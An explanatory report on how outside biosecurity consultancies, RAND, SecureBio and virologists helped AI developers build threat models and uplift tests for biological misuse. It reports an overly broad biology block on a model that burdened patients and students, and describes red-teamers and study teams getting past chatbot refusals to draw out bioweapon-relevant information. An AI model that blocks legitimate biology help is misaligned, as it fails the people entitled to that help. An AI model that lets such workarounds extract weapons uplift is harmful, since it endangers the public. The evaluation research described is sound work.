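# How outside biosecurity experts shaped AI developers' biological threat models

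## Biological threat models and the specialists who help write them

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test how much those models could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all cover biological weapons in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which severe risks a developer tracks and how it responds when a model poses them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for prioritizing biological risk: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and laboratory equipment and supplies have become cheaper and easier to get. Anthropic also places the danger "firmly" among low-probability, high-impact events and reports that its staff disagree about how large it is.

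A worry that general can't be tested until someone decides who the attacker might be, what obstacles the attacker would face, and where a chatbot could make a difference. Much of that thinking came from biosecurity consultancies, research institutes, nonprofits and working virologists outside the companies.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model sets out who could cause a harm, by what route, with what help from AI, and how bad the result would be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state at least the type of actor, the route of misuse and the AI capability that causes concern. Its worked example features a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 that wants to make an agent from the most tightly controlled tier of the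 US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The choice of agent indicates how bad the result could be. The example also assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups. If so, an AI model becomes worrying when it gives advice on technique as good as a PhD scientist's, in a form that beginners can follow. A sensible test is then whether the model can find the fault in a description of a failed virology experiment.

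If the undergraduates were replaced by a team of trained virologists, with everything else unchanged, a high score on the troubleshooting test would be little evidence of what the model adds, because the team already has the technique. The developer instead has to find out whether the model can shorten the team's work or supply ideas the team would not have reached unaided. Suitable evidence might be hypotheses that specialists judge highly plausible, or correct predictions of the results of unpublished experiments. The comparison group changes from beginners with an internet connection to skilled scientists, and the judges must know the field well enough to tell a good new idea from a bad one that is fluently written.

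Developers and their advisers treat novice uplift and expert enhancement as separate concerns. Novice uplift is help that lets people with little training make or use a known biological threat. Expert enhancement is help that lets trained scientists or well-resourced teams work faster or create new threats.

The threat model also determines what developers can conclude from a test score. In another example, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, since choosing from a list is much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench. A model that scores higher may or may not have that ability, so the developer needs further tests. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to set such thresholds before running the test, so that nobody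 changes what a score means after seeing it.

One test rarely covers a whole threat model. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's work, Bryce Cai described building each test around a single capability and then combining tests into a suite for a given route of attack. Evaluators can recombine the tests if concern shifts to a different route.

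### Where the distinction between novices and experts came from

The division between two kinds of attacker goes back to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which Jonas Sandbrink wrote as a doctoral researcher at Oxford. Sandbrink distinguished large language models from what the paper named biological design tools, systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink argued that language models would mainly make existing knowledge available to more people, while design tools would mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that the most sophisticated groups could do. With both, more people might reach that higher ceiling. Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative and published the classification so that others could look for evidence.

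Developers kept the two effects but associated them with types of user instead of types of software. The paper contains a good reason for this. Sandbrink expected language models to help people operate design tools, and thought that language models fine-tuned on biological data might one day become the most powerful design tools. This would blur the distinction between the two kinds of software, but developers could still distinguish a beginner from a virologist.

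The paper's influence on the developers is harder to establish. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which the large developers belong, cites Sandbrink and two other works as "similar discussions" of help for low-skilled attackers. The citation shows that the industry knew the argument, but not that the argument affected any decisions. The Forum also found that its members and the wider biosafety community fully agreed only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled actors. Several companies' frameworks also covered skilled users, but agreement on including them was not unanimous.

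Sandbrink's paper also broke up an idea on which much of the later dispute turns. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in writing. Sandbrink, drawing on earlier scholarship, distinguished three forms:

- *Somatic* knowledge is in the hands, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. A chatbot may leave this barrier largely untouched.
- *Weak* tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has properly written down but that someone could put into words. A good AI assistant might supply it.
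- *Communal* knowledge arises where several specialties meet, and a model with a wide range of learning might partly stand in for the missing colleagues.

Sandbrink's paper uses the historical case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written protocols but still failed at an important laboratory step. Sandbrink suggested that tailored troubleshooting might have changed that, though the cult's programme had other troubles too. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, Roger Brent and McKelvey argue that assessors have given tacit knowledge far too much weight and that this may have created a false sense of security.

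In June 2023, the same month as Sandbrink's paper, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew attention to novices in particular. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) divided non-scientist students and instructors, none with graduate training in the sciences, into three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4, limited to 25 questions, and to several other chatbots. The groups spent an hour trying to get the chatbots to guide them towards causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and described in outline how people obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic agents, language models could make those agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

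The exercise alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Soice and colleagues described it as qualitative, without preregistration, repeated prompts or detailed records. They wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and they thought none of the four pathogens was especially likely to cause one. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, and they could use search engines on their own devices during the hour. Sandbrink pointed out the largest gap, which was that no comparison group looked for the same information using the internet without a chatbot. The students also did no laboratory work. The exercise did show that people with no background in biology could get this material from a chatbot quickly, and that the refusals companies had trained into their models did little to stop them.

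### Measuring the help, and why developers needed outsiders

Sandbrink's objection leads to the idea of uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. To measure it, researchers give two groups the same task, let one of them use the model, and compare the results. If researchers compare each new model with the tools available that year, the measured uplift can stay flat while the absolute danger grows, because the ordinary tools are improving too. A baseline fixed at some past year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time. The Frontier Model Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question. It also cautions that uplift in information may not be enough to produce a weapon, since an attacker still needs materials and somewhere to work.

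Red teaming has a different purpose, which is to find what a model could contribute to harm. People play the adversary or probe the model for dangerous output. A taxonomy of biological safety tests from the Frontier Model Forum emphasizes that testers can follow up on what the model has just produced, which a fixed list of questions does not allow, and can come across risks that nobody had listed. In biological red teaming, specialists usually use the model themselves, whereas in an uplift study they set the task and mark the answers, and the participants may be complete beginners.

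AI developers had hired for machine learning, and few of their staff had grown a virus or studied a weapons programme, so they needed people with that experience. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023) reports that the company's earlier published red teaming relied on crowdworkers. An ordinary crowdworker can recognise an insult or a slur, but a developer needs a virologist to judge whether a confidently worded answer about virology would work in practice, and so whether it is dangerous or just wrong.

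The subject's sensitivity was another obstacle. Governments know things about possible attackers' plans and intentions that companies do not. Anthropic acknowledges this when describing what it learned from working voluntarily with Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test models before release. People who have worked for biodefence agencies bring some of governments' judgement about attackers with them. Sensitivity also makes publication difficult, because a detailed account of what a model got right could be an information hazard, true information that could help someone cause harm. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in its public report, which again requires qualified people outside the company.

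Both 2023 papers recommended outside assessors. Sandbrink wanted independent audits before release, including expert red teaming. Soice and colleagues wanted third parties skilled in judging catastrophic biological risk to examine every new language model larger than GPT-3, a 2020 system. Two of the paper's five authors, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, held positions at SecureBio, which later did this kind of work.

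### The outside organisations and how they work with developers

Some of these specialists work for developers under contract. Others depend on grants, publish independent research or give advice without a formal tie. An organisation may do several of these at once.

Rocco Casagrande founded Gryphon Scientific, a biosafety and biosecurity consultancy that advised government and commercial clients for almost twenty years. It helped Anthropic probe its models for biological risk early on. On April 29, 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join the firm. Later documents therefore refer to Deloitte instead of Gryphon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, records that Deloitte graded the attack plans in an Anthropic uplift trial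 and that two recruitment firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants.

Signature Science is a similar contractor. Stephen Turner, who worked there for many years before returning to a university, recalls in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that the job was nominally in industry but was in practice US government work. A web profile titled *SecureBio*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists a set of long virology tasks that Signature Science, Deloitte and SecureBio developed together.

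SecureBio has the widest range of arrangements. Esvelt, the senior author of the MIT exercise, founded it, and its AI team measures what models can do in biology. In *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, SecureBio says it is interested in both lower barriers to known agents and scientific insight that could contribute to new ones. Ben Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that the team tripled in size during 2025. It licensed its tests to several frontier developers, assessed models before release, and supplied lists of dangerous topics that developers used to filter training data. That year it also received a multi-year philanthropic grant, grants from the developers' industry body, a contract with CAISI and a share in another with the EU's AI Office. Some of its grants are small and specific, such as the $18,550 that Open Philanthropy recommended for an online dashboard of models'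 scores on biology tests.

When SecureBio assesses a particular model, it sometimes asks the developer to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money. It discloses which in its public reports, and it refuses funding that depends on the results. Payment is only one way developers can influence this work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that access to models varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of the testing themselves, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings.

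RAND, a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organisation with a long history in US defence policy, reaches developers mainly through published research. For example, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by Jeffrey Lee, Worland and colleagues, examined whether AI agents could choose and operate the specialised software that Sandbrink had put in a separate class. Developers are free to ignore such studies, but the Frontier Model Forum cited a 2024 RAND report alongside Sandbrink's paper in its brief on thresholds.

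Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs experiments with people in real laboratories. It was formerly called Panoplia Laboratories and has worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the group's best-known study, a randomised trial with 153 participants in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether AI models' strong scores on biology tests translate into better laboratory work by novices. Trials on this scale are expensive, and developers sometimes share the cost. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention.

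Individual academic virologists have the loosest ties to AI developers. Some write test questions, or answer them to give evaluators a human score to compare with the model's. Others join red-teaming exercises or comment on drafts. Much of this work is barely documented in public. The Frontier Model Forum says that people from academia, industry and government took part in its discussions of thresholds, but does not name them. Anthropic says that "consultations with biodefense experts" informed its decision to focus on non-experts.

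Virologists as a profession do not endorse the threat models either. The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in her satirical essay *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, dismisses the "scenarios" popular in biosecurity as speculative fiction about pathogens, which people usually turn to when they have no evidence. Her criticism applies to some extent to any threat model, since each one begins as a story about an attack that has not happened. Whether it holds for a particular threat model depends on how far that model's assumptions, such as the one about laboratory technique in the STREAM example, hold up when tested.

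## Expert workshops and question lists behind the first threat models

In February 2023 Gryphon Scientific began working with language model developers to reduce the risk that people would misuse their models to cause biological harm. The work started when Anthropic asked Gryphon to red-team its models. The fullest public account is *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), which Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, sent that December to a forum on AI risk held by Senator Chuck Schumer. Casagrande is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

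Anthropic had already published its own account in its July 2023 post on red teaming. It reported more than 150 hours of work with "top biosecurity experts" over six months, or a little under four full-time weeks for one person. Anthropic does not name Gryphon in the post, so the hours may include other specialists. The dates and descriptions match well enough that the two documents almost certainly cover much of the same work.

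### The question list

Anthropic and its experts began by defining threat models. They asked what kind of information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate the model's answers would have to be, and how often. Accuracy and frequency matter because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information in a row.

Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, covering the whole pathway to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to carrying out an attack. Gryphon's staff on the project had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Anthropic gave its experts a secure interface to a model, without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and the experts spent part of their time learning how to get past the model's refusals. The aim was to find out what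 information the model could produce, whether or not an ordinary user could get it.

Casagrande reported that the models gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the pathway, though the help differed by user. Experienced scientists could learn about the parts of a weapons programme that no scientific training covers. People with less training could get help choosing, obtaining and handling a pathogen, and troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. A Gryphon employee who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic judged the model's advice on common problems with that virus to be at a postdoctoral level. The first question list thus covered both novices and trained scientists, although Anthropic's later tests concentrated on novices.

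Anthropic sounded more guarded, saying its models could "sometimes" produce expert-level knowledge, infrequently in most of the areas studied and more often in others. Casagrande wrote that the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Both statements can be true, because a model that sometimes answers nearly every question correctly may still get most of them wrong on any given try.

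### Why Gryphon repeated its questions

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and an invented one the next. Gryphon therefore asked every question at least ten times.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in five. A tester who asks once will probably see a wrong answer and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a tester who asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing the correct answer at least once. Ten attempts are much less useful for measuring how often the model is right. Even if all ten answers are wrong, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

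A model's reliability matters more to beginners than to experts. A trained virologist who can recognise a correct answer may need to see it only once, but a beginner who receives ten different answers has no good way to choose among them. The problem gets worse over a long task. If a plan has ten steps and the model is right 80% of the time on each, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. At 95% per step it is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the user catches none of them, which is too pessimistic about most people. Still, it shows why a modest gain in reliability could turn a model that misleads beginners into one that helps them.

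### What the trend across versions was taken to show

Gryphon then looked for such a gain by working with the developers to test model versions that simulated the performance of models available several months or a year earlier. Casagrande says more than a dozen questions were "asked 10,000 times", but not whether that means each question or all of them together. Either way, each question was asked at least hundreds of times, enough to detect a change of a few percentage points. The versions simulating earlier models did significantly worse.

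Casagrande concluded that the next generation of models, which might arrive as early as 2024, would make fewer mistakes and fabricate less than those of 2023. In his view, Gryphon would probably have judged the risk low if it had done the study a year earlier, because models did not yet understand scientific concepts, but models that could "truly aid misuse" might already be available a year after the study.

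The trend is good evidence that the models' knowledge was improving quickly, but weaker evidence about when they would become dangerous. Gryphon published no scores, and Casagrande does not explain how the developers simulated the older models. The comparison covered a year at most. Extending the trend forward also assumes that the improvements that fixed earlier errors would fix the remaining ones. They might not fix all of them, because the hardest steps depend on knowledge that few people have written down.

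Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar extrapolation in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*; Amodei, 2023). He said that some steps in causing biological harm required knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks, and that models could already fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers put guardrails in place, which could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack.

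More broadly, Amodei based this forecast on growth in the resources that go into a model. He estimated that the number of chips used in training grew two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. He offered no calculation linking that growth to accuracy in biology, relying instead on the red teaming and the general record of AI progress. The next day Anthropic published the same forecast, saying that the risks might materialise in two to three years "rather than five or more".

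Like the MIT classroom exercise, the red teaming had no comparison group that used only the internet. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and that the effect was probably small but growing fast. Among other experiments, it still wanted to compare the model with a search engine. By December 2023 Gryphon had helped RAND with a first small comparison, but Casagrande called the lack of a large enough one a major shortcoming of the work so far.

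The findings still had practical effects. Amodei testified that after discovering the risk, Anthropic trained its models to respond less often to potentially harmful requests about biology and built systems to identify and stop users who broke its rules. Anthropic also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests it could repeat on each new model. By March 2024, its published approach included a set of "advanced bioweapon-relevant questions". If people below expert level improved their accuracy on these by more than 25% compared with using Google alone, Anthropic had to discuss the result with relevant experts. Anthropic has not published the set, so outsiders cannot tell how many of Gryphon's questions it includes.

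### The forecast three years on

The two-to-three-year window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Shortly before it opened, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier model. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called the decision precautionary and did not announce that the predicted danger had arrived.

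Anthropic went further in August 2026, writing in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its Claude Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. That was three years and two weeks after the forecast. Judged by Anthropic's assessment of the model, the forecast was about right on what models would be able to do. Casagrande's suggestion that such models might exist in 2024 looks too early, at least for Anthropic's products. In September 2025 the company still said that Opus 4 and its close relatives were the only models for which it could not rule out meaningful help to attackers.

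The forecast's success needs some qualification because Anthropic both made the forecast and judged the outcome. The forecast also concerned models without guardrails, so the absence of an AI-assisted biological attack neither confirms nor refutes it.

Evidence from actual use suggests a somewhat different attacker. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* covers a company report on eight months of misuse. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, read it as showing "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Amodei had warned mainly that AI would let a wider range of people carry out an attack, whereas a state programme may already have trained staff and money.

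### The workshops and their wider list

All the work described so far assumed that the harm to prevent was a biological weapon used against people. Anthropic hired Gryphon again to question that assumption and describe the highest-priority misuses of biology in general, so Anthropic could train its models not to help with them.

Gryphon held a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them which misuses they considered dangerous, what missing knowledge currently prevented each one, and whether a future language model could supply it. Casagrande gives five examples of what came out, all described as things a model might explain how to do:

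- collapse an ecosystem;
- degrade the quality of life of an ethnic minority group;
- cripple the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that depends on biological products and processes;
- gain access to, or disrupt, laboratories that study dangerous pathogens;
- reconstruct information that someone has removed from sensitive scientific documents.

Ecosystem collapse and damage to the bioeconomy are harms in themselves, though they may not kill anyone directly. Recovering redacted information causes harm only if someone uses the information, but it could help with many kinds of attack, including a pandemic, which most threat models already cover. A developer that tests only for complete weapons pathways could miss this capability.

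Casagrande justified the breadth by saying that the field should not view AI safety "with a narrow lens" and that safeguards should catch many possible bad outcomes. The statement omits the participants' names, how likely they thought each scenario was, and how far they agreed. The list is a useful guide to what experienced people worry about, but a developer could not use it to decide how to divide a testing budget.

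### The case for a narrow list

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) address that decision in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published with researchers from other universities in July 2024. They surveyed what twelve AI developers had made public about their biological testing by March of that year. Six had published nothing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had described their methods in detail and stated the thresholds that would prompt action. Developers and policymakers had no shared view of which biological risks were most worth preventing.

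Pannu and colleagues argued that testers cannot check a model for every possible accident or misuse in biology, and that even if they could, the resulting restrictions would do too much harm to science and epidemic preparation. They recommended starting with capabilities that could lead to human pandemics, or to similar events in animals, plants or the environment, because there may be little chance to stop such harms once they begin. The later peer-reviewed version, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, sharpens this reasoning by noting that toxins and pathogens that do not spread between hosts can hurt large groups of people, but that the damage is "self-limited". It also acknowledges that ordinary biosafety practice gives more attention to less serious but more common accidents.

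Pannu and colleagues disagreed with the workshops' method as well as their breadth. Gryphon had collected scenarios, but Pannu's group wanted developers to test for capabilities, such as the ability to design an agent that spreads more easily, rather than rely on particular scenarios or lists of pathogens. They cited a National Academies panel that had thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. They started with seven categories of risky research that US policy had already identified. These capabilities matter whatever the user intends, so the approach also covers accidents, which a list of misuses leaves out.

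Still, the two lists overlap more than the words "broad" and "narrow" suggest. An engineered plant disease that destroyed an ecosystem or a major crop would count as a high-consequence harm for Pannu and colleagues. Their examples of worrying capabilities include designing agents that affect particular ethnic groups. They give lower priority to damage that does not spread, such as disrupting a laboratory or attacking a local biotechnology company. They were also concerned largely with models trained on biological data, while Gryphon studied chatbots.

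The choice between the lists depends partly on how much a broad list burdens legitimate users, and Fable 5 provides some evidence. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent them to a less capable model. Weeks later it narrowed the block, which in its tests reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. The original block placed a large burden on legitimate users, including patients asking about laboratory results and students learning biology, and the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development even after the change. But Anthropic also showed that a company can block broadly for a time while it works out which requests are dangerous. It blocked broadly because harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart, not because it had adopted a longer list of harms.

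Kevin Esvelt, the SecureBio founder who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, would accept more of that drawback. In MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, he argued that companies cannot fix a problem if no expert warns them, and that they should censor more of biology. His point favours workshops like Gryphon's, because a company that starts with a short list may never learn what it left out. Pannu and colleagues have the better argument about where limited testing effort should go first. A developer can follow both by consulting widely to look for dangers and using a short list to decide which tests come first.

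### What reached Anthropic's policies

Anthropic commissioned the workshops, so its rules are the natural place to look for their effect. These include its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models, and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from the models themselves.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, banned weapons and dangerous materials designed to harm or kill people but did not mention biology. It may predate the end of the workshops. A later version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, prohibited biological weapons by name, along with modifications that help them evade detection or medical treatment. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* adds a separate ban on altering biological agents to change properties such as transmissibility and virulence. Those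 properties closely resemble the research categories that Pannu and colleagues recommended, though both could have drawn on the same US policies.

The rules on weapons have thus become more detailed, but the five workshop examples have not joined them. None appears by name in the universal standards that bind every user. General rules written for other purposes cover parts of some of them:

| Workshop example | Nearest rule in the current usage policy |
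|---|---|
| Collapse of an ecosystem | No rule on ecosystems; the ban on altering biological agents covers changes to how long they persist in the environment |
| Harm to an ethnic minority's quality of life | Ban on discriminatory practices based on race or ethnicity |
| Damage to the bioeconomy | Ban on disrupting critical infrastructure, with examples such as power grids and water treatment but not farming or biotechnology |
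| Access to or disruption of pathogen laboratories | Bans on unauthorised access to computer systems and on evading controls on acquiring weapons |
| Reconstruction of redacted information | Ban on gaining access to confidential data without permission |

The last example fits least well, because someone who works out the missing part of a published paper from other public sources has not broken into anything or obtained a confidential file.

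Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is narrower still. Its biological thresholds cover only weapons capable of catastrophic damage and include none of the five examples. For novel weapons, the standard is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic has given general reasons for keeping its framework narrow, but it has not publicly explained what it decided about each workshop example. The framework is meant to focus on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and societal impacts research for other concerns. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave a similar reason for the design of Claude Opus 4's safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he said the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block every one.

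Those reasons explain well why the thresholds leave out laboratory disruption, but they are weaker for ecosystem collapse. The framework's description of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which the loss of a major ecosystem might cause. The thresholds omit ecosystem collapse because they are built around weapons, and no published document explains why they should be limited in this way.

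The workshop list may still have influenced the models in ways the policies do not show. Casagrande said the list was meant to guide training, and Anthropic does not publish its training data or the full rules for its biology filters. A model could therefore refuse to help someone destroy an ecosystem even though no policy mentions ecosystems.

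## Attack-planning studies with a control group

Casagrande told the Senate forum that Gryphon's red teaming could not determine whether the dangerous biological information a chatbot provided was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or even a library would have provided it just as well.

RAND began studying that problem in the summer of 2023 with Gryphon's help. In October it announced that language models could produce outputs that might help someone plan a biological attack. It did not yet know how much this added to the real danger, which it would judge by comparing teams that had a language model with teams that had only the internet.

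The comparison changed what counted as a dangerous answer. RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), calls an answer "unfortunate" if its content is potentially problematic, and "harmful" only if it could substantially increase the risk that a malicious actor poses. By that standard, an alarming transcript is not evidence of added risk if a public health agency has the same information on its website.

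### RAND's experiment

Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, played the attackers in 15 teams of three. Twelve of those teams formed the main experiment. RAND wrote four scenarios, each setting out an attacker's aims, target and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company.

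Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and each of the other two also had one of two chatbots, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B without naming the products. RAND assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours per member, and none did laboratory work.

RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Not all the researchers were specialists in bioterrorism, but RAND mainly wanted to know whether a chatbot could supply that specialist knowledge. The main experiment tested teams with some relevant training rather than beginners.

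Eight adjudicators, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored them individually, then met for two days. For each plan, the adjudicators who had given the lowest and highest scores explained why, the others added their points, and everyone submitted a final score.

RAND calculated each plan's viability score by multiplying its biological and operational scores and taking the square root. This penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

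| Average score, 12 main teams | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Both chatbots | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |

The teams with a chatbot did slightly worse overall. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of the p-values here is close to that. No plan reached 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" range begins.

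The teams' accounts suggest why the chatbots helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, so its users went back to internet searches. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to work around its safeguards and check its answers. One LLM B team said it had got the information it needed but received the lowest viability score of the 12, which suggests that users' impressions of a chatbot are a poor substitute for independent scoring.

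RAND ran three extra teams on one scenario, all using chatbots. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND had no similar team working with the internet alone, so these scores can't show whether the chatbots helped beginners.

The third extra team was skilled at getting past chatbots' refusals and scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 teams. RAND attributed its success mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the chatbot. Only four experts scored this plan, and they did so without a group discussion. Discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar reduction would have put this team behind the best LLM A team, which scored 5.11. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's membership probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

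### How large an effect RAND could detect

With only 12 teams in the main experiment, a chatbot would have had to make a very large difference for RAND to notice it. The calculation starts with the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from team to team. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1/8 + 1/4), because eight teams had a chatbot and four did not. That comes to 0.61 standard deviations. With so few teams, a difference has to be 2.23 times this uncertainty to reach significance at the usual level:

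2.23 × √(1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 1.4 standard deviations

Viability scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the chatbots would have had to change the average by about 1.2 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues put this threshold at about 1.0 points, which is correct if the calculation allows the two groups' scores to vary by different amounts. A true effect equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of significance, the true effect would need to be about 1.7 points, or 1.9 standard deviations.

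RAND estimated that it would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as 0.22 points. Based on the published scores, a standard two-sided test would need about sixteen times as many.

The 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect on viability runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have raised the internet-only teams' average score from 3.5 to 4.3, which still means a plan with multiple flaws. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that these two products, with their safeguards on, did not turn teams like these into competent attack planners, though they may still have helped somewhat.

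RAND's public summary was worded less carefully than the report. The newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) says the results suggest that "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor, while the report says the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### Casagrande's earlier account of the results

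Seven weeks before that newsletter, Casagrande had described the same experiment differently. He told the Senate forum on December 6, 2023 that groups with a language model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", but that there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams. He thought the chatbots might make errors too often to help plan a scientific programme with many steps, or that researchers unused to chatbots might have prompted them badly.

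The final report's findings match what he said about the science but not what he said about operations, where the combined advantage was 0.31 points (p = 0.41). Neither RAND nor Gryphon seems to have explained the discrepancy publicly, but the report contains some clues.

Casagrande may have been using earlier scores. The adjudicators' discussion lowered the average score, and because there were only four internet-only teams, small changes to the scores of one or two plans could determine whether a result was significant. This is a guess, since he does not say which scores he used and the report does not date the adjudicators' meeting.

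He may also have had LLM A mainly in mind. The teams using it outscored the internet-only teams on operations by 0.88 points (p = 0.14). A more lenient test, which looks only for improvement and assumes that both groups' scores vary equally, would give a p-value of about 0.055, so slightly different scores could have produced a statistically significant result under that test. But LLM A's operational score was the most favourable of four results, two for each chatbot, and Mouton and colleagues point out that one favourable result in four could easily be chance.

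Even if the operational advantage was real, it may have come from how teams divided their time. In one scenario, the LLM A team scored 4.50 on operations and 1.25 on biology, the lowest biology score of all 15 plans. RAND thought this team had probably concentrated on operations rather than biology. The chat logs did not show whether LLM A had supplied the knowledge behind its teams' better operational scores. The final report is therefore the better guide, and the operational advantage is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

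### OpenAI's study of experts and students

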